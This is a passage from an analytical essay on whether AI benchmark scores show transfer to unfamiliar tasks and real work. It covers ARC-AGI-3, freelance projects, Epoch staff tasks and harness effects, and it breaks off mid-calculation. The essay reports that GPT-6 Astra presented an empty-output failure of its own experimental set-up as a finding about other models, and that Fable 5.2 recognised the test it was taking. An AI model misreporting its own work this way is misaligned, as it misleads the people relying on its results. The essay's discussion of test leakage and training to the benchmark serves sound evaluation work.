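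The results on the sealed games make it much less likely that leaked games were the main reason for commercial results such as Astra's score. Systems built on weaker open models did well on the sealed games, which could not leak, so systems can learn the games without having seen them before.

### Had the models practised on similar games?

A developer who wanted a better score could generate similar games and train on them, as with the earlier puzzles, without access to the private games. The public release included software for running games at high speed, and Astra was tested a little over five months later. OpenAI was paying attention to the benchmark by then, as shown by its July article, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but that article covers the software around the model, not the model's training.

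The private games' unfamiliar mechanics only partly protect against this kind of practice. All 135 games use the same grid, the same few controls and the same sequence of levels, beginning with an easy one that introduces the controls. A model trained on lookalikes could learn to press each key once, note what moves, assume that the first level is a lesson, and look for whatever resembles a target. This routine would help with the private games whatever their mechanics, but would be of little use outside this format.

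Comparing scores on the public and semi-private games doesn't show how much exposure to the public games helped a model either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games and 7.78 per cent on the semi-private ones. Exposure could explain some of that difference, but the foundation deliberately made the public games easier, so a model that had seen neither set should also score higher on them.

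Whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games matters for ARC Prize's theory that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the domain. ARC Prize designed these games so that such knowledge would not help, yet Astra scored 62.7 per cent without tools. If OpenAI did not train it on similar games, the theory is wrong, or at least much too strong. If OpenAI did, the theory could still be right, but the benchmark no longer measures what ARC Prize intended. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and does not say which explanation it believes.

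An outside tester could help determine, without seeing any training data, whether GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol on the grid games because it had practised on such games. The tester would give both models a few newly invented tasks with hidden rules in another format, such as a simulated machine that the model operates by typing commands and reading numbers. If Astra led by as much as it does on the grid games, practice on grid games would be a poor explanation for its lead. A much smaller lead would suggest that Astra had learned the grid-game format.

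### Are grid games a good sample of the unfamiliar?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he welcomed its use of explicit symbolic models of each game, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. But he called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Like the foundation, he expected models to do best where results can be checked.

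The design of the games partly supports his doubt. Every game is deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and a player needs to see it only once. If a control worked only 80 per cent of the time, an agent that tried it once would have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly recording that it did nothing. Three tries would reduce the chance of seeing only failures to 0.8 per cent, but would take three times as many moves. The scoring therefore favours agents that draw firm conclusions from single observations, which is efficient in these games but would be a bad habit in a laboratory or a business.

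Other features make the games easier to learn than most unfamiliar work. The screen doesn't change while the player is thinking, and completing a level confirms that the player has found the goal. The player can undo many mistakes or recover from them by restarting. Running a business offers few of these advantages. ARC Prize acknowledges most of this and describes the benchmark as tightly bounded in scope and its games as closed-ended. It does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence.

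The success is still not trivial, because the player has to infer the goal. Most benchmarks state what counts as success, but here a model has to work it out from a few coloured shapes. Having to work out the goal is also common in real jobs. Within the limits of small deterministic games, the December scores look like what Chollet called broad generalisation.

Results on other tests of unfamiliar tasks are mixed. Scores on tests in obscure programming languages rose from almost nothing within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. The models had documentation for the languages, so they didn't have to discover the rules, but they had to write longer and more exact solutions than on ARC-AGI-3.

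Vending-Bench results match ARC-AGI-3 results less closely. GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' comparison in September, as its ARC-AGI-3 score would suggest, but Claude Fable 5.2, which leads on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, came twelfth in November. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, and Fable recognised the test, which may have distorted its result. Even so, a model can be excellent at finding the rules of a closed game and still bargain badly with suppliers, where there are no fixed rules to find.

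Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Models released before its details become public cannot have been trained for it, so their first scores will be the most informative. But the new benchmark will probably also be harder, which could lower scores too. It would help if the foundation made some easy tasks in the new format, because a model that failed even those would probably be struggling with the novelty.

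## Do test scores predict performance on real work?

A company choosing a model for design or research work has to guess from published scores how well the model will do. Grid games and obscure programming languages test how a system handles unfamiliar problems, but they aren't work that people are paid to do. Some researchers therefore take tasks from work that people were already doing, and have people compare the results with a professional's. Developers did not choose these tasks, so a model is less likely to have practised them. Using human judges also lets researchers test the many jobs where results can't be checked exactly.

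### Buying past work from freelancers

The best-known test of this kind covers paid freelance work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They collected 550 projects this way, discarded most of them in several rounds of checking, and added some from elsewhere, for a final set of 240. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

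Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the product the professional delivered. An agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority verdict counts. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

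In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, achieved 2.5 per cent, or six projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. In their written reasons, the judges cited poor quality in 45.6 per cent of all the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7 per cent, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6 per cent, and inconsistencies in 14.8 per cent. Some submissions had more than one of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of the eight minutes the client had asked for. In other submissions, a house looked different from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

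These failures have different implications for transfer. A corrupt file is almost no evidence of whether the model could have designed the house, and a better harness might prevent the corruption. A complete but childish drawing is stronger evidence that a skill is missing. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking required looking at a building from several sides or playing a game.

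The judges agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it appears, because two judges who each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree 95.1 per cent of the time, almost always on a rejection. At a random acceptance rate of 41 per cent, they would agree only about 52 per cent of the time, so high agreement is much stronger evidence now that models succeed more often.

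The projects are not a random sample of freelance work either. The researchers left out team jobs and jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring. Models are probably better at programming than at most other freelance work, but the researchers also left out back-end programming because it was hard to judge on their platform. So an automation rate of 40 per cent doesn't mean AI could take over 40 per cent of freelance jobs.

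### From 2.5 per cent to 41.3 per cent

Scores rose slowly at first and then much faster. The middle rows of the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last three come from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
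| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Part of the rise came from better harnesses. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety provided a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. A second agent criticised the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The 2025 agents had much less help. The difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is better evidence of a change in the models themselves, since Anthropic published both figures together. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3 per cent is about six points either way, so chance can't explain a 20-point lead.

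The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent that opened both products and compared them. It adjusted the agent's strictness until the agent accepted about 3 per cent of older models' work, as the human judges had. The agent then accepted far too many of the newer models' projects: 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3 per cent for the human judges, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 per cent.

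One bathroom design suggests why the automated judge passed too many projects. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the room that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, a kind of computer use that agents find hard. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, but a company that relied on it to decide whether an AI model was good enough would have expected two to three times as many usable projects as it got.

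Task length did not predict success. The models did at least as well on projects that had taken people longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon could not summarise these results.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI, which also tracks benchmark scores, ran a smaller test on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents available some tasks from Ho's own job, and they failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to other staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same background information as a new employee,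 and one attempt at each task without help.

People graded the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported this as an important finding about those models. Astra could run the experiment but didn't recognise its own set-up as the cause, which is a failure of judgement more than of technique. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer given the same task made a simple one.

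In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for the two newest leading models and four others. None met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to improve a draft by reviewing it.

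The way Epoch chose the tasks partly explains why there were no passes. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, no model will ever pass, however much work AI takes over.

A model with an average score of 65 per cent may complete very few tasks in full. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently 65 per cent of the time. It will meet all ten on 1.3 per cent of tasks. If it meets each one 82 per cent of the time, it will meet all ten on 14 per cent. A similar pattern appears in AA-Briefcase, a test built from thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest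 share of the test's criteria but met all of them on only 3 per cent of tasks.

### Two models with the same index score

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. On the staff tasks, Astra scored 65 per cent and Fable scored 17 points higher. The table shows these figures alongside earlier ones from Mantell and Stewart and from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

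| Model | Capabilities Index | Epoch's staff tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% | About 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | – | About 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 174 | 65% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% | 41.3% |

An employer who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. Yet Epoch's staff would have had to correct Astra's work on 35 per cent of the requirements, about twice as many as for Fable. Between the October and November rounds, Fable's index score rose by eight points and its staff-task score by 17. Astra's index score rose by about five points, but its staff-task score did not improve.

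The sample is small. If the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A true difference of only a few points would be surprising but possible. The freelance results also fit the index better, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tie on both measures. A Remote Labor Index score for GPT-6.2 Astra would be a useful check. If it were near 20 per cent instead of 40, two separate tests of real work would contradict the tie on the index.

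No single model is best at all real work either. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx, a test of 206 tasks from 14 data suppliers, in fields where it expects AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, despite its poor results in software engineering. An employer therefore has to consider which test resembles the job. For simple jobs, the choice of model may hardly matter. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most purposes Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5, although its automation rate is about twice as high. If both models can already do a task, their scores on harder tasks won't predict a difference in how well they do it.

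### What a common factor can mean

A single index is useful only because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch's index describes this pattern with a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The formula assigns each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Fitting all these numbers together lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. But two models with the same capability number have the same expected score on every benchmark, so any difference between their actual scores counts as error.

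Some of that "error" reflects real differences in a model's ability between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated a separate index for each field. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Lee gave Astra an overall score of 166, but by late October Epoch's score for it was 169. Differences of two or three points on the index are therefore too small to base a choice on.

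Correlations between test scores don't show why the scores are correlated. Dhar and colleagues trace this argument back to a dispute about human intelligence between the psychologists Charles Spearman and Godfrey Thomson. Spearman attributed the correlations between people's test scores to a general ability, but Thomson showed that they could arise without one. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, and each test draws on a random 50. Two tests will share about 25 skills, so people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though there is no general ability.

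With AI models, developers' spending can have the same effect. Suppose three laboratories build 100, 200 and 300 training environments for tax returns, and the same numbers for chemistry. Their models' scores in the two subjects will rise together even if nothing learned about tax helps with chemistry. A common factor may therefore reflect general ability, or only that the richest laboratories train more on everything the benchmarks cover.

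Only a general ability should carry over to work that no laboratory prepared for. The match between the Capabilities Index and the Remote Labor Index therefore suggests general ability if laboratories have not prepared for freelance work, but they may have. Developers now report Remote Labor Index scores when they release models. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample, and at that price 10,000 similar projects would cost a laboratory about $410,000, before checking and cleaning. There is no public evidence that Anthropic bought such projects, but keeping the test projects private would not have prevented it from doing so.

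Developers are less likely to train models on Epoch's staff tasks, because the tasks depend on one small organisation's habits and a model that learned them would earn little money. Training on the tasks themselves is therefore a weaker explanation for the 17-point difference, although Anthropic may have trained more on research and office work in general.

### Predicting from the demands of each task

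One way to improve on a single number is to describe each task by what it requires, as Zhou and colleagues (2025) did in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of a particular field, and had a language model rate about 16,000 test questions on them. One scale measures how unlikely a question is to appear on the web or in textbooks, which gives a rough estimate of its novelty without access to the training data.

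A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A simplified example with two scales shows what this adds:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's ability | 5 | 2 |
| Model B's ability | 2 | 5 |
| Demands of a legal research task | 4 | 1 |

Both models average 3.5, so a single index would predict the same result for each, but their profiles predict that A will probably succeed and B will probably fail.

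Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the ratings whether each of 15 models would answer a question correctly. It predicted better than programs that used only the wording of the questions. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and whole benchmarks that the programs had not been trained on, the situation facing someone with a new kind of task.

The method has not yet been tested on tasks as long as a freelance project. Its questions came from existing benchmarks with known answers, so the result shows transfer from one benchmark to another. A bathroom redesign has dozens of demands, some of which become clear only during the work. A much harder test would be to rate the 240 freelance projects on such scales and predict each model's successes before the judges see the work. This would also show whether a project's demands can explain results that the time people needed for it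 couldn't.

### Are checkable and open-ended work drawing apart?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check exactly, and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but unevenly. If they are right, scores in mathematics and programming will become worse and worse guides to how well AI does most other work.

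The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, even though no program can check whether a client would accept work such as an animation. This rules out the strongest reading, in which only checkable skills improve. But models also improved quickly at checkable tasks over the same period. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, models went from struggling to finish the video game Slay the Spire, where the program records whether the player won, to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

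Whether the gap is growing depends on how one measures it. If success on verifiable tasks rises from 20 to 80 per cent while success on open-ended ones rises from 2 to 30 per cent, the gap grows from 18 points to 50. But the odds of success are about 12 times as high on the verifiable tasks at the start and about nine times as high at the end, so by that measure the gap shrinks. Once scores on the verifiable tasks approach 100 per cent, the gap in points has to shrink too, unless someone adds harder tasks.

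"Open-ended" also covers two difficulties. A task may have no exact check, or it may leave the worker to decide what to attempt. The freelance projects mostly have only the first, because a client has already described what to make. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that isolates the second. Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique to match one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' techniques measurably improved performance, but the best achieved only 15 per cent of the gain from the human technique.

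| | Someone has specified the result | The worker decides what to attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact measurement** | Computer-checked proofs of known theorems: completed | A new training technique: at most 15% of the human gain |
| **Human judgement** | Freelance projects: 41.3% accepted | Epoch's research design: below staff standard |

The cells use different units, so they can't be ranked. Still, the agents in the upper right did badly despite having an exact measure of success, which a simple division into verifiable and open-ended work would not predict. This may be partly because their ideas were expensive to test. Rejecting a bad idea for a proof takes little work, even for an open conjecture, where mathematicians supply the statement but not the method. Each new training technique needs an experiment, and Owen and Bye's agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

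Models still score low on other broad tests of professional work. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that no model reached 25 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, and that every agent scored zero on the hardest tier. The models tested included Fable 5, so the results predate the models that did best on the freelance projects.

The judges' reasons for rejecting Fable 5.2's freelance projects would test Kapoor and colleagues' claim more directly. A program can detect corrupt files, missing parts and videos of the wrong length, but it can't reliably assess whether a design looks professional. If the failures a program can detect have nearly disappeared since 2025 while poor quality remains common, the recent gains came mainly from the part of the work that programs can check. If both have fallen at a similar rate, the supposed chasm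 is not growing on these projects.

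## When does a low score show a failure of transfer?

A benchmark score doesn't show why a model failed, whereas a judge who rejects a freelance project can open the files and see whether the design is poor or merely failed to export. A model that does badly on unfamiliar tasks may have failed to transfer its skills, but there are at least six other explanations.

| Why else the score might be low | How a tester can check |
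|---|---|
| The system could not perceive the input | Ask it to describe the input, or supply the same content in another form |
| It lost its record of earlier steps | Rerun the test with the whole history kept |
| It lacked tools or time | Raise the limits and see whether the score moves |
| It misread the request or the reply format | Give it a very easy item under the same instructions |
| The new task is also harder | Have people do both versions |
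| The grader made mistakes | Have an expert read a sample of the failures |

### Faults that look like missing skills

Some of these faults are ordinary. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test of robot control, Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 24 per cent of the core tests in Google's harness and 29 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. When Google's content filter blocked a reply, Google's harness ended the session, while Codex sent the request again. This may explain part of the difference in scores.

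A model can also score low because of the reply format. One of the set-ups in *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) stops a task after the third reply that the software cannot parse, so a model could choose the right actions and still fail. The paper distinguishes skill at a task from skill with its interface, and uses several formats, including plain text, JSON and XML tags.

A harness can even create what looks like a transfer gap. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind of work:

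| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 61.7% | 8.0% | 53.7 points |
| Claude Code | 57.3% | 45.0% | 12.3 points |

Whatever went wrong in Terminus-2, the model could do far more than 8 per cent of the tasks in the second test. A tester who used only Terminus-2 would have concluded that the model's skill had collapsed. The gap between the two drops was much smaller for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, which fell by 26 points in Terminus-2 and 20 in Claude Code.

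Harnesses don't always matter this much. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three coding harnesses on seven models and found that none led consistently. In its most precise comparisons, eight of the 12 differences between harnesses were within five points. Evaluators should therefore test for a large harness effect rather than assume one whenever a favoured model does badly.

Even the people who made a test can find it hard to judge whether one set of tasks is harder than another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation made its public games easier than its private ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, which fits the paper's description better. The policy also treats a change in the gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign of overfitting, but this works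 only if testers know how large the gap should be.

Grading mistakes can raise scores as well as lower them. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a harness called Kepler that scored 100 on all the public games. Kepler's author also reported an earlier perfect run that was invalid because the games' source code had leaked to the agent. An expert should therefore read some of the successful runs too.

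### Two settings and a threefold gain

The ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules players have to discover, led to the best-documented dispute of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers found that the official harness made learning harder by discarding the model's hidden reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

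If each of a screen's 4,096 cells takes one character, the model could look back over about 42 screens, but people need about 50 moves to complete a single level of one public game.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces the oldest part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. The gain was about threefold. Measuring it from the 7.8 per cent would make it look fivefold, but that score comes from different games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 per cent with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2 per cent, although those scores also come from different sets of games.

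The finding cast doubt on an earlier diagnosis in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which studied 160 replays and attributed the failures to the models. The models identified what a key did but not the rule behind it, mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and cleared levels without learning from them. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, and the model never recovered from its error.

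Lost memory could have caused some of this behaviour. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering which familiar game it was playing, as a player might if it could not reread its own reasoning. But memory loss is a poor explanation for Opus 4.7's false theory, because the model remembered that theory. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) makes the related point that clearing a level can leave several explanations of the rule open.

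Rerunning a model in a different harness is a better test of how much memory mattered than studying replays, which show only what the model did with the memory it had. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent on the semi-private games. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), it scored 50.2 per cent on the public games, using a harness that provided a memory system and instructions for modelling each game. The two sets of games differ, but hardly by enough to explain such a rise.

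### Which part of the memory mattered?

The harness in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent has both settings. ARC Prize calls it the Provider Adapter, and ran the model in it and in the standard harness at several levels of reasoning. The last row of the table combines ARC Prize's score for the standard harness with a figure reported in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

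| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter runs were also cheaper. At the maximum setting, the cost fell by a third, to $17,332, because the model needed fewer moves and fewer tokens.

The score still rose by more than 60 points with reasoning switched off, even though there should have been no hidden reasoning for the adapter to preserve. Most of that gain probably came from summarising old moves instead of dropping them, or from how the adapter formats the conversation it returns to the model.

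Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, separated these components for another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model played four public games in four versions of the foundation's harness:

| Old moves | Invited to take notes | Hidden reasoning returned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
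| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

The first version is close to the standard harness, and the last is the Provider Adapter. Summaries and notes together recovered 86 per cent of the difference between these two versions without returning any hidden reasoning, which fits Astra's result.

The evidence is thin, as Lencevicius acknowledges. Each average uses only one run per game, and the adapter already had a large published advantage on those games. Two runs of one game in the same version of the harness scored 58 and 18.

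A simpler experiment in the same paper explains why losing memory hurts on some tasks and not on others. Lencevicius showed a small model, GPT-6 Luna, a fact that it would need much later, then dropped the early part of the conversation. The model succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it could not, slightly fewer than guessing among the ten options would give. With the full history, it succeeded every time, whether or not it could look the fact up.

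A harness that drops old moves may hurt an agent's performance only a little in a software project, where the agent can reopen the files, but a lot in a game with hidden rules. The game's screen shows the current position after each move, but not the rule the agent inferred twenty moves ago.

### General memory or a strategy for the test?

A better harness can raise a model's score without revealing a skill the model already had. The foundation invited researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0 to 97.1 per cent. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0 with or without the harness.

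*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions from this. The first is that the models can perceive the games, since Opus 4.6 won TR87 using the same grids of numbers. That is convincing for TR87, but the model scored zero on BP35 and may not have understood the screen there.

The paper's other conclusion is that gains from specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. The Duke harness's failure to carry over to BP35 supports this, but the harness did carry over to TR87, which was also not one of the three games for which the researchers had built their harnesses.

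In a reply to OpenAI reported by The Decoder, François Chollet said that harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3, or containing knowledge of its format, are not allowed for official scores. General settings are acceptable if any customer can use them and they were not developed for the benchmark. Under this rule, OpenAI can use its two settings but not a list of tips for grid games.

Many harnesses provide both general and game-specific help. The one from Duke lets the model write code to search its own record of past moves, which would be useful in almost any long task, but its builders also had particular games to work from. Researchers can separate the two kinds of help by removing one at a time. With GPT-5.5, *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* replaced its memory system with plain text files, and the score on the public games fell from 50.2 to 38.4 per cent. When it kept the memory system but replaced the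 instructions for modelling a game with simpler ones for testing guesses, the score was 41.7 per cent.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found a larger contribution from added skills. Its agents improved their own harness as they played. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 on the public games when it could change only its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write new tools and instructions for itself. Because the agents wrote the tools themselves, this gain is better evidence of the model's ability than a gain from a strategy supplied by a person would be.

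Moving a harness to another kind of task can also test how general it is. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes its theory of a game as a program, checks it against every past move, uses it to plan, and stops as soon as a prediction fails. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with this harness and 58.7 per cent in Claude Code, which also lets the model keep notes and run programs. The paper also tests the harness on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with it and 11 with a basic harness. The harness therefore helps with more than the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-3, although both benchmarks consist of closed games with rules that a program can reproduce.

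Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments and only need the right harness. The results support this if "ability" means carrying out a good method that someone else has supplied. To transfer its skills unaided, a model would also have to choose the method. When they stopped Schema from interrupting a plan after a failed prediction, Opus 4.8's score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9 to 52.4 per cent. The model often continued with a plan after the screen had shown that it was wrong.

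*Continual-ARC* (2026) found a similar lapse when agents met the same puzzles repeatedly. They could have saved their solutions and reused them, but most did not measurably reduce their effort. Agents did well when instructed to write a program for each puzzle, check it, save it and reuse it. *Continual-ARC* attributes the lapse to both the models' judgement and the harnesses' prompts. A customer can fix it with a better prompt, but there may be no expert to write one for a task that nobody foresaw. A low score without guidance therefore does show a failure of transfer, though the agent may have the skill and fail to apply it.

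### Which score measures the model?

The foundation argues that its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, so differences in score come from the models and not from their developers' software. It also argues that a truly general system should not need special help with a new task. In the prompt, the foundation tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can write down anything it may need later.

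OpenAI replies that it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so testing them without that reasoning measures a product that nobody uses. The comparison with people supports OpenAI's argument, because the human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

Both scores measure a model together with its software. Under the standard harness, a model faces both a new game and a new arrangement for remembering it. Astra's 62.7 per cent shows how well it handled the two together. Its 99.9 per cent is better evidence of whether it could learn the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent understated what that model could learn.

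Models can be compared only if they are tested with the same harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9 per cent score, which many reports compared with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that only Astra's standard-harness score is comparable with Sol's. The improvement on that harness is still very large, but part of the gap between 7.8 and 99.9 per cent comes from the harness rather than the model.

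Chollet conceded that letting each developer use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize now labels each result with the harness used and says the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

### Building a test of transfer

The same precautions apply to tests of ordinary work, such as a company's test of whether a model that approves expense claims can handle unusual rules.

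The tester first states the target distribution, which here is claims in English under the kinds of policy firms commonly use. The developer can check this against its training records, but an outsider has to infer it from the uses the developer advertises, and should say so.

Next, the tester chooses a single shift. The test might keep the same claims, length and layout but replace the policy with rules that no firm uses, such as spending limits that depend on the day of the week. If the new version were also in French and used different software, the tester could not tell whether the new rules caused a low score.

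The tester writes familiar and unfamiliar items in matched pairs, with the same number of rules and the same number of steps to a decision. Trials with people can reveal badly matched pairs. The tester should not use the model's own results to select items, because dropping items the model gets wrong would remove the effect under study.

Testing people on the same items shows how much harder the unfamiliar ones are. The people need the same instructions as the model and the same chance to take notes, and they should be new to the unusual rules. The comparison also depends on which people are counted. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, six of the ten people who tried one game finished all seven levels, and one finished none. The benchmark's baseline leaves out people who failed a level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent, so a model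 can score far below 100 and still beat most people.

The tester must finalise the harness and the analysis before the main test. Tuning should use separate practice items, as in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), which develops harnesses on five games and holds back 20 others for the test. The tester should also plan how to handle failed runs and people who make little effort, since dropping only one of the two would bias the comparison.

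Lencevicius's study illustrates how much such rules can matter. Lencevicius registered the analysis in advance, then raised a limit on summary length after seeing some runs fail, and replaced one run. Returning hidden reasoning accounts for 57 per cent of the gap between the harnesses with the replacement run, and 35 per cent under the original rules. The paper reports both figures, so readers can see that the result depends on one run.

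The last requirement is to report uncertainty, preferably from repeated runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* describes a case where one run alone would have suggested a harness effect that the other runs did not support. The foundation's policy is one run per model. If every game varied as much as the one that scored 58 and 18, an average over 55 games would still have a standard error of about four points.

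### Calculating the transfer gap

Suppose the expense test produces these results, with 200 independent answers in each cell:

| | Familiar rules | Unfamiliar rules | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| People | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

The transfer gap is the model's fall less the fall in the human group:

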